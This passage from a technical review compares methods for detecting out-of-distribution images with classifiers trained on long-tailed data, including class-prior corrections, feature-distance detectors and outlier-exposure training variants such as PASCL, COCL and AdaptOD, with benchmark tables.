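Subtracting the class priors from the scores barely helps, probably because most of the 1,000 priors are too small to change the scores much. On imbalanced CIFAR-10, where the priors are large, subtraction lowered the AUROC of MSP by seven points with CIFAR-100 images as the out-of-distribution data.

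Reweighting raises the energy score's AUROC by an average of 13.1 points across four datasets. The gain is 27.1 points on iNaturalist and between 6.9 and 9.3 on the other three. On Textures, AUROC rises from 42.4% to only 51.7%, which is about chance.

The last row of the table shows that the cosine weight does better alone than when it multiplies the energy, so energy contributes nothing useful to this gain. In effect, the correction replaces the energy score with a measure of how far the prediction is from the class prior.

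That measure is also unstable. Jiang and colleagues tested it on ten random training sets with the same tail index, and its average AUROC was 65.5%, 12 points lower than on the single set. The standard error on iNaturalist was 7.1 points. They didn't test reweighted energy on the ten sets, so its 13-point gain comes from one training set and may be unusually large.

The gain also depends on the network and the data:

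| Classifier and unknown images | Energy | Energy times cosine weight |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, tail index 8, four datasets | 60.96 | 77.87 |
| MobileNet-V3, tail index 8, four datasets | 69.84 | 74.89 |
| ResNet-50, imbalanced CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | 83.61 | 85.40 |
| ResNet-50, imbalanced CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | 70.89 | 71.03 |
| Full ImageNet, nearly balanced, four datasets | 89.01 | 88.99 |

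Reweighting is harmless on full ImageNet, so there is little risk in applying it when an engineer isn't sure how imbalanced a training set is. It improves detection least on near-OOD images.

Another possible correction is to divide each class probability by the class prior and use the largest ratio, p_y(x)/π_y, as the score. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, average AUROC rose slightly, from 60.0% to 61.6%. It rose from 64.0% to 81.8% on iNaturalist but fell by 9 points on SUN and 12 on Places. With the CIFAR-10-LT priors, an image given 100% probability of being a truck scores 248, while one given 100% probability of being an airplane scores only 2.5. An image given 10% for every class scores 25, so it ranks as more in-distribution than the airplane.

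### Rare classes gain and common ones can lose

Jiang and colleagues also measured how a correction affects common and rare classes separately. They used GradNorm, the gradient-based detector that Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. A larger gradient of the divergence from an even spread indicates a known input. For the weights of the last layer, its size works out as

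‖h(x)‖₁ Σ_y |p_y(x) − 1/K|

where ‖h(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The correction replaces 1/K with π_y.

On CIFAR-10-LT, the second factor before the correction is 1.8 for an image that the model classifies with full certainty as either an airplane or a truck. After the correction, it is 1.2 for the airplane and 2.0 for the truck, so this correction also favours rare classes over common ones. For an image whose output equals the class prior, the factor falls from 1.0 to 0.

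The measured results follow the same pattern. Here, common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20, and the figures are AUROC in per cent on the same ResNet-101:

| Unknown images | Common, before | Common, after | Rare, before | Rare, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68 | 87.56 | 82.51 | 93.38 |
| SUN | 73.13 | 68.13 | 75.13 | 81.82 |
| Places | 68.86 | 61.71 | 71.64 | 78.51 |
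| Textures | 51.61 | 52.56 | 58.62 | 69.40 |

Rare classes gain 6.7 to 10.9 points. Common classes lose 5.0 points on SUN and 7.2 on Places, so unknown scenes become harder to tell apart from common classes. Medium-sized classes gain on all four datasets, but by one point or less on SUN and Places.

Jiang and colleagues say the correction overcomes GradNorm's confusion between rare classes and unknown images. But before the correction, rare classes trailed common ones by only 0.2 points of AUROC on iNaturalist and led on the other three datasets. The correction created a new gap of up to 17 points, with common classes harder than rare ones to separate from unknown images.

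The FPR95 results give more support to their description. Before the correction, FPR95 was 3 to 9 points higher for rare classes than for common ones. After the correction, it was lower for rare classes on all four datasets.

GradNorm's overall gain is also smaller over the ten random training sets than on the single set. The correction raised its average AUROC from 71.3% to 76.1% on the single set, and from 72.4% to 75.1% over the ten. At tail index 2, where the imbalance is mild, the average over the ten sets rose by only 0.3 points.

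### Multiplying by β(x)

Liu and colleagues derived the factor β(x) to convert the probability that an input is known under the training class proportions to the probability if all classes were equally common. They mainly use it during training, but they also applied it to an already trained detector on CIFAR-10-LT. That detector was an extra output trained with outlier images to separate known inputs from unknown ones, rather than an MSP or energy score.

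| Version | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06 | 88.72 | 33.39 |
| β(x) with constant γ | 90.34 | 88.45 | 32.10 |
| β(x) with γ from another model | 90.86 | 88.95 | 30.80 |
| β(x) used during training | 92.23 | 91.92 | 29.95 |

The version with constant γ uses only the class prior. It raises AUROC slightly but lowers AUPR by 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues next took a second model that had learned γ during training, fitted a quadratic curve to that model's γ values across the predicted classes, and used the curve to correct the first model. This gave a little over a third of the AUROC gain from training with β(x), and three quarters of the FPR95 improvement.

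This version doesn't really avoid retraining, because it requires training a second model. It would be more useful if one fitted curve worked across many datasets, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10-LT. Their baseline was already strong, so we can't tell from the result how much β(x) would help an ordinary classifier with an AUROC nearer 70%.

### Removing each class's average logit

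Another way to remove a bias towards common classes is to estimate it from the logits. Gursoy and Mansard do this in TriScore, a detector from October 2026 that combines energy with two other signals. They average each class's logit over at most 5,000 held-out known images, subtract that average μ_y, and compute the energy from what is left:

E(x) = −T log Σ_y exp((f_y(x) − μ_y)/T)

The centred energy score is meant to remove an advantage that some classes have in every image. On its own, it had an average AUROC of 81.3% over four ImageNet networks, compared with 81.8% for ordinary energy, and Gursoy and Mansard don't recommend it as a replacement.

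They tested centring only on networks trained on ImageNet, which is nearly balanced and so leaves little class-size bias to remove. The result therefore gives almost no evidence about whether centring would help after long-tailed training.

We can work out what centring should do for an ideal CIFAR-10-LT classifier. Assume, as before, that every known image fits its own class 100 times better than any other. The answer depends on the class proportions of the held-out images:

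| Image | −E, no centring | −E, centred on balanced images | −E, centred on long-tailed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 6.46 | 4.23 | 3.12 |
| Truck | 3.09 | 4.23 | 4.65 |
| No evidence for any class | 3.21 | 2.30 | 2.43 |

Centring removes the class prior exactly when the held-out images are balanced across classes, giving the scores of a classifier trained on equal classes. It removes too much when the held-out images follow the training proportions. The average "airplane" logit is then high partly because 40% of the images are airplanes, and centring subtracts this evidence along with the bias, so the truck now scores 1.5 higher than the airplane.

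An engineer would therefore need about the same number of held-out images from each class, or would have to weight the classes equally when averaging. Either way, the average for a rare class would come from few images.

*Standardized Max Logits*, a method for spotting unexpected obstacles on roads, avoids this problem by grouping the images by predicted class. As *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) defines it, the score is

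S(x) = (max_y f_y(x) − m_k) / s_k

where k is the predicted class, and m_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of the top logit over all training pixels with that prediction. Because each class has its own mean, a common class can't inflate the mean of a rare one.

After long-tailed training, the method may still mistake new examples of rare classes for unknowns. A network that has memorised its 50 training examples of trucks gives them high logits, so the logits for new trucks would fall below the "truck" mean. Computing the mean from held-out trucks would avoid this, if there are enough of them.

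### Changes that the logits can't show

Every correction so far uses only the logits, except the corrected GradNorm, which also uses the length of the feature vector. If a known and an unknown image have identical logits, the logit-only corrections give them identical scores, however they adjust for class size.

Two images can have the same logits even when their features are very different. Adding a vector δ to the features leaves every logit unchanged if w_y · δ = 0 for every class y. Take two classes with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no bias terms. A known image with features (6, 1, 0) and an unknown one with features (6, 1, 9) both get logits of 6 and 1. Both have an MSP of 99.3% and a −E of 6.01, although the third feature separates them easily.

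Real networks have many such directions. A ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate features, and the ten weight vectors of a ten-class network span at most ten dimensions. Changes in the remaining 502 or more dimensions don't affect the logits.

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the feature directions that don't affect the logits carry useful information. They applied NuSA, a score that measures what share of a feature vector's length lies in the directions that do affect the logits, to a network trained on ImageNet. NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures, higher than any of the logit-based scores they tried. It did worse on iNaturalist because it ignores which class an image resembles, and telling known from unknown images in that dataset depends on fine distinctions between classes.

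Their own detector, ViM, therefore combines features and logits. Up to a change of scale that doesn't affect the ranking, it is

S(x) = −E(x) − α‖r(x)‖

Here r(x) is the part of the feature vector outside the directions in which the training features vary most, and α scales its length to match the average top logit. ViM averaged 90.9% on four sets of unknown images, compared with 86.6% for the best of the other detectors. In Gursoy and Mansard's tests on four ImageNet networks, ViM averaged 85.4%, compared with 80.7% for energy. The training data was nearly balanced in both cases.

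In networks trained on long-tailed data, Peng and colleagues measured how much the features within each class vary in directions that leave the logits unchanged. This variation was often larger for rare classes than for common ones, so the logits miss more of the variation among rare-class images. The result doesn't prove that unknown images differ from known ones in those directions.

### A detector that uses distances between features

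In May 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a post-hoc detector that uses the whole feature vector. It works in five steps:

1. Run every training image through the finished network and record its penultimate features h.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length, z = h/‖h‖, so that only its direction matters.
3. Average the scaled vectors of each class to get one centre μ_y per class.
4. Subtract from each training vector the centre of its class, and use the differences from all classes together to estimate a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely images spread around their centres in each direction.
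5. For a new image, compute the distance to every class centre and keep the smallest:

d(x) = min_y (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_y)

A large distance indicates an unknown input. The distance is a form of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. A difference of 0.2 adds 1 to the distance in a direction with a variance of 0.04, but 100 in a direction with a variance of 0.0004.

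The covariance matrix for N training images and K classes is

Σ = (1/(N − K)) Σ_y Σ_{i in y} (z_i − μ_y)(z_i − μ_y)ᵀ + λI

The last term adds a small λ to the variance in every direction. Without it, the matrix would have no inverse if the training images had zero variance in some direction.

Steps 2 and 4 deal with two effects of the long tail. In the networks that Peng and colleagues plotted, the feature vectors of rare classes were 13% to 49% longer than those of common classes, though one might expect them to be shorter. This may be because training methods that compensate for class size raise the logits of rare classes, and longer features are one way to do that. Whatever the cause, dividing each vector by its length stops the length from affecting the distance.

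Sharing one covariance matrix across classes makes up for the shortage of images in rare classes, because the shared matrix is estimated from all 12,406 images in CIFAR-10-LT. A matrix estimated from n images of a single class covers at most n − 1 directions. That is 49 of 512 for the 50 truck images, and four for a class with five images.

Its weakness is that common classes dominate it. Airplanes supply 40% of the differences and trucks 0.4%, so the detector treats trucks as varying in much the same way as airplanes. The truck centre still depends on just 50 images. Jiang and colleagues objected to feature-based detectors in general because the averages for rare classes are less reliable.

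The class prior doesn't appear in the distance formula, so a rare class isn't penalised directly for its size. It can still be at a disadvantage if its features are poor or its centre is in the wrong place.

### An earlier version of the detector

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) had already proposed nearly the same detector for balanced data, with unit-length features and a shared covariance matrix. Across 44 ImageNet models, they found that scaling features to unit length consistently improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance.

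Their explanation is that the distance relies on each class's features following a normal distribution with the same covariance. With hundreds of dimensions, vectors drawn from such a distribution have nearly the same length, but real features from many networks vary far more in length. In one transformer, SwinV2-B, the unscaled detector treated images with long feature vectors as unknown and those with short ones as known, regardless of what the images showed. It therefore tended to accept plain black or single-colour images, which often produce short feature vectors.

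Scaling also brought the class variances closer to the shared variance in SwinV2-B, where a measure of the difference fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The measure stayed at 0.05 in a vision transformer on which the unscaled distance already worked well.

Peng and colleagues' contribution is therefore mostly the test on long-tailed networks, together with the term λI.

### How it compares with energy

The clearest comparison uses PC-ERM, Peng and colleagues' cross-entropy network with a correction for the class priors. They also tested versions of the distance without the scaling or the shared matrix:

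| Score on PC-ERM | CIFAR-10-LT, AUROC | CIFAR-10-LT, FPR95 | CIFAR-100-LT, AUROC | CIFAR-100-LT, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.32 | 50.56 | 67.96 | 73.05 |
| Energy | 85.06 | 50.50 | 73.44 | 67.64 |
| Distance, unscaled, one matrix per class | 46.49 | 92.15 | 50.40 | 91.26 |
| Distance, unscaled, shared matrix | 45.39 | 90.61 | 54.81 | 90.77 |
| Distance, scaled, one matrix per class | 77.65 | 53.60 | 71.95 | 66.46 |
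| Distance, scaled, shared matrix | 85.67 | 46.38 | 78.35 | 56.92 |

The full detector's AUROC is 0.6 points higher than energy's on CIFAR-10-LT and 4.9 points higher on CIFAR-100-LT. The 0.6-point difference is too small to rely on without repeated training runs. The detector's FPR95 is 4 points lower than energy's on CIFAR-10-LT and 11 points lower on CIFAR-100-LT.

Peng and colleagues emphasise a much larger gain, from 46.5% to 85.7%, but their baseline is the unscaled distance, which did no better than guessing. Scaling the features to unit length accounts for most of this gain. Sharing the matrix makes little difference when the features are unscaled, but adds 8.0 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 6.4 on CIFAR-100-LT once they are scaled.

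Energy may do worse on a classifier that lacks PC-ERM's correction for the class priors, and that would widen the detector's lead. But the distance might also do worse on such a classifier.

Across the 22 networks that Peng and colleagues tested, the detector has a higher AUROC than energy on 15. Its average lead is 1.5 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 2.5 on CIFAR-100-LT. It beats energy on 12 of the 14 networks trained without extra outlier images, but on only three of the eight trained with them. On one of the other five, the AdaptOD network for CIFAR-100-LT, it scores 51.4% against energy's 67.2%. Outlier training teaches a network to show in its outputs that an image is unknown, so there is less reason to look beyond the outputs.

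Two other post-hoc detectors that use features also did fairly well on long-tailed data. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10-LT, NECO reached 85.2% and fDBD reached 87.9%. NECO uses the main directions of variation in the features, and fDBD uses the distance to the decision boundaries. MSP scored 72.3% in the same paper, although the three detectors may not have been run on the same networks.

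None of these comparisons separates common classes from rare ones, so the detector's higher average on CIFAR-100-LT could come from better treatment of rare classes or from common classes alone. The detector also needs the training images, or at least the class centres and covariance matrix computed from them, whereas the energy score needs only the logits.

### The weak result on ImageNet-100-LT

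Peng and colleagues also tested the detector on ImageNet-100-LT, a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, with other ImageNet classes as near OOD inputs. PC-ERM raised AUROC only to 63.5%, from 52.9% for the unscaled distance. FPR95 was 84.1%, so the detector accepted most of the unknown images. They give no MSP or energy figures for this dataset, so we can't tell whether the detector still outperformed those scores.

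The same detector did much better on the other seven networks, with AUROC between 74.9% and 88.3%. The network trained with PASCL had the highest AUROC, and it classified 66.3% of the known images correctly, compared with 46.4% for PC-ERM. With the same detector, changing how the network was trained raised AUROC by 25 points.

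## Can a different way of training restore reliability?

Training with extra images that stand in for unknown inputs restores much of the lost reliability, but not all of it. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers on balanced and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without such images. The table gives the energy score's AUROC, in per cent, averaged over six sets of unknown images:

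| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes, ordinary training | 91.55 | 79.78 |
| Long-tailed classes, ordinary training | 80.33 | 64.08 |
| Long-tailed classes, with extra images | 92.56 | 77.75 |
| Balanced classes, with extra images | 96.83 | 85.85 |

With the extra images, the CIFAR-10-LT classifier slightly outperforms a balanced one trained without them, and the CIFAR-100-LT classifier comes within about two points of its balanced counterpart. But balanced classifiers also improve when trained with the extra images, and they then lead by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on CIFAR-100. The long-tailed sets are also smaller than the balanced ones, so imbalance may not account for all of the remaining gap.

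### Two ways to train on outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, adds a second term to the usual loss. The extra images, called outliers, should contain none of the known classes. If x is a known image of class y and x′ is an outlier, the loss is

L = mean[−log p_y(x)] + λ mean[−(1/K) Σ_j log p_j(x′)]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K, so minimizing it trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly on outliers. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for an even spread and 5.14 for a prediction of 97% for one class and 0.33% for each of the others. The detector then uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as before.

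The NeurIPS paper that proposed the energy score also proposed training on it directly. Its energy margin loss is

L = mean[−log p_y(x)] + λ (mean[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²])

On CIFAR-10-LT, Choi and colleagues set m_in to −23 and m_out to −5. A known image therefore adds an energy penalty only when its −E is below 23, and an outlier adds one only when its −E is above 5. A known image with a −E of 20 and an outlier with a −E of 8 each add a penalty of 9.

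The energy margin loss also constrains the shared offset in an image's logits, which cross-entropy does not, but it doesn't require an outlier's probability to be spread evenly across the classes. An outlier with a logit of 4 for "airplane" and −4 for each of the other nine classes has a −E of 4.0 and no energy penalty, although its MSP is 99.7%. A network trained this way therefore needs the energy score as its detector.

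In the paper's experiments on balanced CIFAR-10, fine-tuning an already trained WideResNet for ten passes through the data lowered FPR95 from 33.0% with the ordinary energy score to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 73.6% to 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for outlier exposure. Classification error changed by about half a percentage point or less.

Under long-tailed training, which loss works better depends on when the outliers are introduced. In the CIFAR-10-LT comparison by Choi and colleagues, networks that saw outliers from the start had an AUROC of 89.8% with outlier exposure and 89.3% with the energy margin loss. When outliers were introduced only during fine-tuning, the AUROC was 85.0% with outlier exposure and 91.9% with the energy margin loss. The training schedule alone can change the result by more than many newer methods do.

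### Why standard long-tail remedies barely help

Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three methods that improve classification on long-tailed data: reweighting (which makes each example of a rare class count more in the loss), τ-normalisation and logit adjustment. On CIFAR-10-LT, outlier exposure alone had an AUROC of 89.92%, and the combinations had 89.34%, 89.58% and 89.46%. Repeated runs of outlier exposure had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, so these results show no benefit and only weak evidence of harm. On CIFAR-100-LT, all four figures were between 72.1% and 72.7%.

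The problem may be outlier exposure's target, which is an even spread of probability across the classes. In the COCL paper, Miao and colleagues argue that this is a poor target for a long-tailed classifier, and they trained the network to put outliers in a class of their own instead. With that change, the same three remedies raised AUROC from 89.9% to 90.5%, 91.0% and 91.6%. The remedies therefore seem to be useful for detection but to conflict with the even-spread target.

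### Moving rare classes away from outliers

PASCL, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, changes the features. For each training image x from a rare class, it adds the loss

L_c(x) = −mean_p log [exp(z(x)·z(p)/τ) / Σ_a exp(z(x)·z(a)/τ)]

Here z(x) is a vector computed from the penultimate features, p runs over other images of the same class, and a runs over the other rare-class images and the outliers. The temperature τ is 0.1. If a truck has a similarity of 0.9 to another truck and 0.7 to an outlier, with no other images in the sum, the fraction is 88%. Reducing the outlier similarity to 0.5 raises the fraction to 98%, so training pushes trucks and outliers apart.

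PASCL leaves the more common half of the classes out of this loss because they already separate well from outliers and would otherwise dominate it. The loss also doesn't pull the outliers together, since they don't belong to one class. On CIFAR-10-LT, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 91.1% when they applied the loss to the rarer half of the classes, 89.7% when they applied it to all ten, and 89.5% without it.

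Over six runs, PASCL raised AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT from 89.8% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-100-LT, the gain was 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation of outlier exposure. The small number of rare images probably limits the method. A batch of 256 known images in CIFAR-10-LT proportions contains about one truck, so there are few other trucks to pair it with.

PASCL also uses a second copy of the normalisation layers and last layer to predict classes. Wang and colleagues fine-tune this copy on known images alone, with logit adjustment. On ImageNet-LT, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 45.5% without affecting the detector, but each image must pass through the network twice.

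### Penalising outliers by the class they resemble

Choi and colleagues change which outliers matter most. They run the outliers through an already trained classifier and record the share ω_j that it assigns to each class j. For each outlier, they then compute

Z(x′) = Σ_j p_j(x′) ω_j

Z is high when an outlier resembles a class that attracts many other outliers. Balanced energy regularisation replaces the outlier term of the energy margin loss with

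mean[Z(x′) max(0, m_out + αZ(x′) − E(x′))²]

The paper's printed equation reverses the sign inside the maximum, so it would penalise outliers for looking unknown. The version here follows the description in the paper's text.

Suppose the classifier assigns 40% of outliers to "airplane" and 1% to "truck". Two outliers both have a −E of 8, one classified with complete certainty as an airplane and the other as a truck. With m_out at −5 and α at 10, the first adds a penalty of 19.6 and the second only 0.1. The actual method first makes these shares, ω_j, somewhat less unequal. The weighting targets unknown images that pass as common classes. It also limits how much the outliers lower the logits of rare classes, which have few images of their own to raise them.

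On CIFAR-10-LT, the weighting raised AUROC from 91.9% to 92.6%. Reversing the weights, so that outliers resembling rare classes counted most, lowered AUROC to 90.8% and cut accuracy from 74.5% to 64.2%. On balanced CIFAR-10, the weighting added less than 0.1 points. Both results support the idea that the weighting works by counteracting imbalance.

Liu and colleagues train their detector, ImOOD, using the factor β(x), which converts a detector's estimate from the training proportions to equal classes. ImOOD has an extra output q(x), the estimated probability that an image is known. Ordinary training would minimize −log q for known images and −log(1 − q) for outliers. ImOOD replaces q with q/β in both. After training, the detector needs only q.

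If the network classifies an outlier with a q of 0.3 as an airplane and β is 0.5, the outlier's loss rises from 0.36 to 0.92, so training lowers q more strongly. The effect on rare known images is less clear. Their loss becomes −log q + log β, and the added term doesn't change how the loss responds to q. The adjustment can make training raise q more strongly only if the training code treats it as a fixed number.

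ImOOD's gain comes from a learned correction, not from the class prior. When Liu and colleagues used only the prior in β, AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT fell from 90.1% to 89.8%. It rose to 92.0% when the network learned a factor γ for each class, and to 92.2% when γ also varied by image. The gain is therefore only indirect evidence for the theory behind β.

### Giving outliers a class of their own

A classifier with K known classes can have one more output, trained to recognise outliers, whose probability serves as the detection score. This idea is older than the long-tailed methods. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison on CIFAR-10-LT, NTOM, which adds such a class and concentrates on the hardest outliers, had a higher AUROC than PASCL (92.9% versus 91.0%). However, NTOM classified only 66.4% of known images correctly, compared with 77.1% for PASCL.

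COCL adds three things to the outlier class. For each rare class, the network learns a prototype, a vector that represents the class even when a batch contains none of its images. One loss pulls rare images towards their own prototype and away from outliers. Another draws outliers together and away from common classes. The third change takes place after training, when COCL adjusts the logits:

p_j(x) = exp(f_j(x) − τ log n_j) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x) − τ log n_i)

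The value of n_j is the prior for each known class and 1 for the outlier class, so the adjustment leaves the outlier logit unchanged. With τ at 1 and the CIFAR-10-LT priors, it adds 0.9 to the "airplane" logit and 5.5 to the "truck" logit. Suppose an image has a logit of 2 for "truck" and 3 for the outlier class, with the rest negligible. The adjustment lowers the outlier probability from 73% to 1%. If the logit of 2 were for "airplane" instead, the outlier probability would fall only to 52%.

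The adjustment improved detection more than the two training losses combined. It could have backfired, because an unknown image that resembles a truck benefits from it as much as a real truck does. Miao and colleagues got 89.9% with a plain outlier class, 91.7% after adding the two losses, 92.1% after adding the adjustment instead, and 93.3% with all three. The adjustment also raised accuracy on rare classes from 56.5% to 76.6%.

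### The methods side by side

The COCL paper compares most of these methods on the same data, with FPR95 as the share of unknown images accepted:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT, AUROC | CIFAR-10-LT, FPR95 | CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy | CIFAR-100-LT, AUROC | CIFAR-100-LT, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 74.33 | 85.33 | 72.17 | 63.93 | 89.71 |
| Outlier exposure | 89.76 | 53.19 | 73.59 | 73.52 | 86.30 |
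| Energy margin loss | 91.92 | 33.80 | 74.57 | 76.40 | 76.33 |
| PASCL | 90.99 | 42.90 | 77.08 | 73.32 | 79.38 |
| Balanced energy | 92.56 | 32.83 | 81.37 | 77.75 | 74.86 |
| COCL | 93.28 | 30.88 | 81.56 | 78.25 | 74.09 |

Training with outliers brings the largest improvement, adding 15 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT. Further changes add another 3.5 points. The energy margin loss does not adjust for the long tail, yet it beats PASCL on both datasets and accepts nine percentage points fewer unknown images on CIFAR-10-LT. COCL beats balanced energy by less than a point, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 across runs.

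Liu and colleagues tested ImOOD, which is not in this comparison, by adding it to two of the other methods and reporting AUROC. On CIFAR-10-LT, it raised PASCL's AUROC from 91.0% to 92.9%, but COCL's only from 93.3% to 93.6%, a gain about the size of the run-to-run variation. The gains were larger on ImageNet-LT, from 68.0% to 74.7% with PASCL and from 73.9% to 75.8% with COCL. Their FPR95 figures combine results under two definitions of the measure, so they can't be used to fill the gap in the table.

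COCL improves on outlier exposure mainly for rare classes. On CIFAR-10-LT, it raised AUROC from 82.6% to 91.9% for rare classes and from 96.0% to 96.3% for common ones. FPR95 for rare classes fell from 72.1% to 34.3%. COCL therefore reduces the main weakness of long-tailed detectors without making common classes harder to separate from out-of-distribution data.

COCL didn't help with the unknown images most similar to the known ones. When the known classes were CIFAR-100-LT and the unknown images came from CIFAR-10, COCL had an AUROC of 62.1%, compared with 62.6% for outlier exposure. COCL accepted 94% of the unknown images, while random scores would accept 95%.

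### Learning from unknown images during use

AdaptOD keeps adjusting its score after training. Whenever it flags an image as unknown, it updates a running average P_j of exp(f_j) for each class j. The average starts from the training outliers. Its detection score is

S(x) = Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) / (1 + P_j)

This is the sum inside the energy score after subtracting log(1 + P_j) from each logit. If P_j, the average over flagged images, is 100 for "airplane" and 1 for "truck", the detector divides the airplane term by 101 and the truck term by 2, which gives less weight to classes that attract unknown images.

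Miao and colleagues report that AdaptOD reaches an AUROC of 94.7% on CIFAR-10-LT and 81.9% on CIFAR-100-LT, the highest in their comparison. Without its adjustment during use, AdaptOD scored 92.8% and 77.9%, close to balanced energy. Its lead therefore doesn't come from the new training loss, which rescales each class's energy within a batch so that common classes can't dominate.

The adjustment may not need that loss. Without it, the adjustment raised AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT from 80.3% to 92.6%. This would make it one of the most effective corrections available, but only if enough unknown images arrive for the averages to become useful. That would take a long time at a hospital that sees one unfamiliar condition a month. Unlike the seven existing detectors in the main comparison, AdaptOD learned from the test images, so it had more information. Adding the same adjustment to COCL raised its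 AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT from 93.3% to 93.9%, within a point of AdaptOD's.

### Better features for rare classes

PATT relies more on the known images. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, He, Peng and colleagues model each class's features as a cluster of directions, using the von Mises–Fisher distribution. They derive a formula for the contrastive loss over infinitely many examples drawn from these clusters, so a rare class no longer depends only on comparisons between its few real images. Two further loss terms apply logit adjustment and outlier exposure. After training, PATT strengthens the features that matter for rare classes and weakens those that matter for outliers, then computes the energy score.

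With CIFAR-10-LT as the known data, PATT's AUROC was 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than PASCL's on Textures, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but 1.5 points lower on LSUN. PATT's advantage is clearer in classification. On ImageNet-LT, He and colleagues report that a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy correctly classified 67.5% of common-class images and 13.7% of rare-class images. PASCL raised rare-class accuracy to 36.3% but lowered common-class accuracy to 54.7%, while PATT raised rare-class accuracy to 34.2% and common-class accuracy to 69.7%.

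Other recent proposals include refined separate class learning, from September 2025, and a graph-based detector from November 2025.

### The cost of outliers and the choice of them

Fine-tuning with outliers takes less computation than training with them from the start. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned with 30,000 outlier images, after using 300,000 to estimate the class shares. Each training step processed 128 known images and 256 outliers, three times as many images as an ordinary step with the same 128 known images. Wang and colleagues trained with outliers from the start, for 200 passes through the data. With either method, the engineer needs access to the training set and has to check the finished classifier again.

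Suitable outliers can be harder to obtain than the computing power to train on them. The CIFAR experiments use 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection so close to the known data that the energy paper had to remove CIFAR images from it. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues took 517,711 outliers from 500 other ImageNet classes and drew the unknown test images from another 1,000. The classes don't overlap, but the outliers and test images come from the same source, which makes the test favourable. Even so, COCL's AUROC was only 71.9% in its own paper and 73.9% when Liu and colleagues reran it.

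Training outliers can also differ from the unknown images that a network later receives. In the AdaptOD paper, Miao and colleagues found a large gap between the energies of the Tiny Images outliers and those of SVHN's house-number images. The mismatch is clearer in medicine, where MARVEL trained on everyday photographs and still did poorly on conditions left out of training. Everyday photographs are easy to collect but don't teach a network what an unfamiliar skin disease looks like. Images of other skin diseases might, if a clinic has enough of them and can be sure none shows a known class.

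Synthetic outliers remove the need to collect outlier images. VMF-GOS, from February 2026, uses them for long-tailed detection. Liu and colleagues had earlier combined ImOOD with a technique that samples artificial features from regions where known features are rare. With a MobileNet on Jiang and colleagues' most imbalanced ImageNet subset, this combination reached an average AUROC of 79.5%, compared with 76.6% for Jiang and colleagues' correction based on class priors. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for a network trained on the synthetic outliers without β(x), so the source of the gain is unclear. Engineers using synthetic outliers also have to decide how far from the known classes to place them.

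### The same methods with and without outliers

In Peng and colleagues' comparison of frozen networks, the energy score worked better for PATT when it was trained without outliers, but better for COCL when it was trained with them. COCL has an output for outliers and uses them in both of its additional losses, so removing them takes away much of the method. Only one of PATT's three loss terms uses outliers. PATT's complete detector also uses them to decide how to adjust the features, but a plain energy score omits that step. Comparing a method trained with and without outliers therefore shows how much that method depends on them, not whether outliers help in general.

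Choi and colleagues provide two simpler comparisons, because they fine-tuned ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10-LT, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of MSP from 74.6% to 85.0% but lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 69.8%. The energy margin loss raised the energy score's AUROC from 80.3% to 91.9% and accuracy to 74.5%. Outliers can therefore greatly improve detection for an ordinary classifier, but the tests don't include fine-tuning on known images alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.
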